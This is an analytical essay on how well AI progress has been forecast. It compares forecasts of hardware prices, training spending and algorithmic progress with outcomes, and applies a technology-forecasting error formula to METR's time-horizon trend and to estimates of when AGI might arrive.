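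The loss record shows a sharp break in 2026, where the ECI shows at most the first hint of one. In 2024, the ECI accelerated while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation, which METR published as a hypothesis on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, so a large improvement in prediction need not lead to an equal improvement in benchmark results. If the break in loss carries over to ability, the next few ECI records should also be well above Epoch's trend, which forecasts 170 for the start of 2027 and has an upper limit of 176.

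## Hardware and AI forecasts compared on one scale

Participants in the 2022 XPT forecast chip prices, AI spending and progress in algorithms during the same few months, so their errors can be compared fairly directly. They forecast the lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion calculations per second) on a widely used processor (Question 47), the cost of compute for the largest AI experiment (Question 46), and how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier than when AlexNet appeared (Question 48). About 30 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each question, though only five or six of the experts specialised in AI.

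### Prices, budgets and algorithms in the XPT

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, converted the superforecasters' answers into the units of Cotra's model. The table compares them with the estimates of actual progress cited in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*

| Forecast | Superforecasters' median | Their 90% interval | Best estimate of the outcome |
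|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar in 2024 | 7 × 10^17 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP by 2023 |
| Cost of the largest experiment by the end of 2024 | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million | $50 million in 2022 (GPT-4) |
| Time for training efficiency to double, 2024–2030 | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years | 9 months, from a 2022 study |

All three outcomes suggest that the forecasts were too slow, although none is a measurement from the end of 2024. The experts' median forecast for spending was $60 million. They had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after discussion.

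The superforecasters and experts were most clearly wrong about spending on training runs. GPT-4 had already cost more than the superforecasters expected anyone to spend on a run by the end of 2024. If spending then grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for leading models, the largest run two years later would have cost about $600 million, which is 17 times the superforecasters' median forecast and ten times the experts'. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was only $100 million. Cotra's older forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much better, since spending would have reached $1 billion at about that time at the same growth rate.

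The low forecasts began with a sensible argument that the trend OpenAI had reported in 2018 could not continue. One team pointed out that it would require a $200 billion experiment by 2023 or 2024, which no company could afford. But many forecasters then applied only a modest multiplier to recent costs, as if growth would nearly stop. Instead, spending growth slowed but remained very fast.

The error for chips, a factor of six, is smaller than the factor of 17 for spending, but it is larger when measured in time. If price-performance improves by 33% a year, a factor of six is more than six years of progress, whereas a factor of 17 in spending is only 2.3 years of growth at 3.5-fold a year. This comparison exaggerates how badly people forecast hardware, though. The XPT question left out some gains specific to machine learning, such as calculating with less precise numbers. Some participants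 also used outdated data and unknowingly predicted that future prices would be higher than current ones. A better data source could have corrected their mistakes about the starting point.

The superforecasters also expected the price of computing to fall slowly over the long run. Their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 implied that it would halve every 4.1 years, whereas Epoch estimated that it halved about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2022.

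The outcome for algorithms is the hardest to establish. One team calculated that if the earlier trend continued, the 44-fold gain reached by 2019 would grow to 382-fold by the end of 2024, but most participants expected progress to slow, so the median forecast was lower. They also noticed that nobody was submitting new results to OpenAI's public record of these gains. The nine-month doubling time comes from a later study by Erdil and Besiroglu, and nobody seems to have checked whether that pace continued through 2024.

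Two other hardware forecasts were too optimistic. In Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*, the median forecast from 45 forecasters was that the best graphics cards would score 68 points per dollar on a standard graphics test, but the result was below 40. In a question listed in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 136 forecasters expected the world's 500 fastest supercomputers to reach a combined 3.17 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second), but the result was 2.8. Two questions can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to conclude from the XPT alone that people always underestimate hardware.

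### The hardware formula applied to AI

The formula in *How predictable is technological progress?* lets us compare the trends themselves instead of people's opinions about them. The calculation below is an unpublished illustration. It treats METR's time horizon like the price of a technology, except that ability rises instead of cost falling. It uses the volatility of other technologies because there is no good measurement of volatility for AI.

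A doubling every seven months is a drift of 1.19 a year. Farmer and Lafond's line relating volatility to speed then gives a volatility of

0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19 = 0.92

With seven yearly changes of data and a forecast five years ahead, the average squared error, in units of volatility, is

6/4 × (5 + 25/7) = 12.9

The square root is 3.6, and multiplying it by 0.92 gives a typical error of 3.3 in the natural logarithm. That is a factor of 27 in either direction, or 2.8 years of progress.

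If a forecaster starts from a 12-hour horizon, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, five years of seven-month doublings would raise it to about 4,600 hours, slightly more than two years of full-time work. A typical error would put the result anywhere from one month to about 60 years of work. The forecast is therefore close to useless for predicting what AI will be able to do in 2031, but it is fairly informative about when AI will reach a two-year horizon, because a typical error in that date is under three years.

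The next table shows where the difference from transistors comes from.

| Case | Yearly changes of data | Drift | Volatility | Typical error in level after five years | Typical timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 20 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.9x | 1.3 years |
| Transistors with a shorter record | 7 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.4x | 1.7 years |
| As fast as transistors, but with the volatility expected at that speed | 7 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.2x | 2.9 years |
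| AI time horizon | 7 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 27x | 2.8 years |
| AI time horizon with a longer record | 20 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 11x | 2.1 years |

The speed of progress accounts for most of the error in the predicted level. Raising the drift from 0.50 to 1.19, and the volatility with it, increases the typical error in level from a factor of four to a factor of 27 but leaves the timing error almost unchanged. The short record adds about eight months to AI's timing error. The rest of the timing gap between AI and transistors exists because transistor progress was unusually steady for its speed. AI's timing should be about as predictable as an ordinary technology's.

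The borrowed volatility is the weakest part of the calculation. A drift of 1.19 is outside the range that Farmer and Lafond observed, since DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data, had a drift of 0.84. They also fitted a curve to the logarithms of drift and volatility. It fits less well but gives AI a volatility of 0.57, which reduces the typical error to a factor of eight, or 1.7 years. DNA sequencing was more volatile than either fit predicts.

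The estimated error also depends on other choices. A forecaster could arguably leave out the fraction 6/4, because the 0.92 comes from other technologies and not from AI's own record. That would reduce the error to a factor of 15, or 2.3 years. Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next to match their backtests, and doing the same here raises the error to a factor of about 70, or 3.6 years. The timing error could therefore reasonably be anywhere from under two years to almost four.

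### Was the faster trend a surprise?

By this standard, the acceleration in time horizons since 2024 was not especially surprising. With the data available at the start of 2024, about five yearly changes, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of nine for a forecast two years ahead. In the previous section's backtest, the actual error by February 2026 was a factor of six to 12. With the lower volatility of 0.57, the typical error would be a factor of four. The actual error would then be 1.3 to 1.8 times as large as the typical one on a logarithmic scale, which is still not extraordinary.

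A longer run at the current pace would be harder to attribute to chance. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for five years, it would be about 270 times as long as the trend of doubling every seven months predicts. With a volatility of 0.92, the formula gives about a one in 12 chance of an error at least that large in either direction.

Epoch AI's backtests suggest that the acceleration was real rather than noise. But a forecaster who treated AI as an ordinary fast-moving technology would have given an interval wide enough to include the actual outcome. Many of the forecasters described above had access to the seven-month trend or something similar, yet gave intervals that were much too narrow.

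The comparison may still make technology forecasting look more accurate than it is, because technologies with long cost records are a selected group. Farmer and Lafond dropped gas-fired power plants, for example, which had a drift of −0.04 and a volatility of 0.15. With 20 yearly changes of data, the typical error after five years would be twice the expected fall in cost, equivalent to ten years of progress. A new technology could be more like gas plants than transistors. AI's measures are also selected, since researchers have more reason to keep publishing a trend that shows progress.

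### Units, records and roadmaps

Hardware is easier to forecast than AI, and the usual explanation is that it has better units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale like Celsius, on which each extra unit always means the same increase. The titles of METR's updates reflect the same difficulty, and Kinniment and colleagues report that AI is "getting harder to measure" even as it improves rapidly.

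The choice of tasks can greatly change a forecast. If a forecaster extended METR's trends for five years, the trend from after its January 2026 revision would give a forecast eight times as high as the trend from before it, even without any shock to AI progress.

But good units don't guarantee good forecasts. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of code, yet the trend still broke in 2026. The XPT participants' worst miss was on spending, which has the clearest unit, the dollar. Hardware data have problems with units too. Farmer and Lafond still got useful forecasts from data that included television sets, which improved enormously in quality while their prices fell. Unstable units probably explain much of the disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but not why forecasters missed in the same direction on so many measures.

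A longer record would help only modestly, as the table showed, and it helps even less when a trend breaks. Processor clock speeds rose steadily for decades before they stalled. METR's time horizon has a shorter history, but even a forecaster with 20 years of data would have had to guess that reasoning models would arrive in 2024.

Roadmaps better explain why transistors improved so steadily, since chipmakers and their suppliers worked towards shared targets. They helped outside forecasters less. Cotra wrote in her 2020 report that chip specialists regularly published detailed forecasts of hardware costs, but that she hadn't read them. At least one XPT team cited an industry roadmap, yet XPT forecasters as a whole still started from the wrong price.

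AI companies have never had a shared public schedule of this kind, but one has been proposed for a different purpose. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that each company adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks basing limits on loss has drawbacks. If companies followed such a plan, loss would become easier to forecast, as transistor density was, because companies would partly decide it in advance. But the date of the next step would depend on progress in safety research, which has no long trend to extrapolate.

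### Money, methods and AI's help with research

Dependence on spending explains more, because one company's budget decision can affect several AI trends at once. A larger budget buys bigger training runs, more experiments and more attempts at each benchmark problem. An error about spending therefore causes errors in forecasts that seem to be about something else.

Research budgets matter even when a company trains no larger models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which

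software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles a company's research labour while compute stays fixed, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, so that the extra labour has enough experiments to run, progress becomes twice as fast. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half once the extra compute is counted separately. The two views are partly compatible, because AI's help was a good reason to buy the compute. But the gain from the extra compute depends on the company being able to keep paying for it.

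New methods are the other strong explanation, but two measures of AI progress disagree about when it sped up and by how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began rising 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model between those dates, in September. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out reasoning models as the cause, and companies were already changing how they trained models before that release.

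Hardware has had new methods as well, such as the switch to graphics chips. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in technology trends happen, but are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. The errors they measured include the effect of such breaks. New methods seem to spread faster in AI. A chipmaker needs years to redesign a product and build the factory for it, whereas an AI company can use a new training method in its next model.

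AI speeding up its own research can't explain most of the past errors. The XPT forecasts of 2022 failed well before AI could do much research, and so did the 2024 forecasts of FrontierMath. This speedup could matter far more from now on. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that progress be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it, and that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration kept compounding.

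AI progress may not compound so easily. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just one of its inputs. Chip designers have also used computers to design better computers for decades, and the result was steady exponential growth rather than an explosion, because further improvements kept getting harder. AI might escape that pattern if it can replace nearly all research labour, which design software never did.

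Self-acceleration would be a different kind of problem for the formula from those above. A random walk can include large shocks, but its average rate of progress stays the same. If each gain makes the next one come sooner, the average rate rises, and the past record understates future errors only in the direction of faster progress. Widening a symmetrical interval would not properly correct for this.

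### From a level to a date for AGI

Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, while a typical timing error is two to four years. Ordinary noise in the trend therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement. The most likely source is uncertainty about how measured scores translate into real-world effects, because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, corresponds to AGI.

Hardware forecasts need a similar but much shorter step. A buyer who wants more calculations per dollar can check whether a chip provides them, and engineers can measure even the gap between peak speed and useful speed. For AI, Naam's comparison put the horizon on METR's kind of task at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure for staff requests. Closing that gap would take about seven doublings, which is about four years at one doubling every seven months, or a little over two years at the 3.6-month pace.

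That calculation assumes that ordinary work improves as fast as METR's tasks do. This is doubtful, because the acceleration Epoch AI found was mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If the time horizon on messy work doubled every two years, the same gap would take 14 years to close. Someone can therefore accept the whole measured trend and still expect AGI in 2050 if they think the abilities that matter improve much more slowly than the ones METR measures, or depend on something that can't be measured as a time horizon.

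Hadshar put the XPT superforecasters' medians for prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, and its median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. But one commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* kept Cotra's figures for all three, changed only the compute needed for transformative AI, and got a median of about 2030. Unlike the hardware inputs, that compute requirement can't be checked until someone builds the system.

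### What hardware trends can still predict

Hardware has become a weaker guide to which company will have the best model. In his December 2026 article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining. A commenter on that post pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

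If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-3's level, it would have reached 10^26 FLOP around early 2024. A forecaster who judged these Claude models by compute alone would have placed them roughly two years behind the frontier.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. Inputs are supposed to be the easy part of AI forecasting, so such errors are a problem for forecasts that rely on them. They may also help explain why estimates of algorithmic progress conflict. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 60% share on a logarithmic scale would require algorithms to improve 11-fold a year, well above the *International AI Safety Report*'s range of 2x to 6x. If compute only doubles each year, the same share requires a factor of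 2.8, close to Epoch's estimate of three. Part of the difference could also arise because some estimates count gains after pretraining as algorithmic progress and others don't.

Separating the effects of algorithms and hardware is difficult because some methods help more at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this probably has little effect on companies' own estimates, because they are likely to measure progress every few months, and the scale of training doesn't change much in that time.

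Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. AI chip capacity sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If a company's research compute grew at that rate for a year and nothing else changed, its software progress would become 1.5 times as fast, according to the equation Tadepalli uses. If its budget stayed fixed and chips improved enough to buy 49% more compute after a year, progress would become 1.2 times as fast. Both figures ignore that ideas tend to get harder to find.

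Hardware trends are useful for estimating how many experiments companies can run, how many copies of a model they can operate and how soon a chip shortage might slow them down. Construction plans make some of these forecasts fairly reliable a year or two ahead. Hardware trends are much less useful for predicting what the experiments will find. If algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress, even a perfect forecast of training compute would cover at most 40% of that progress.
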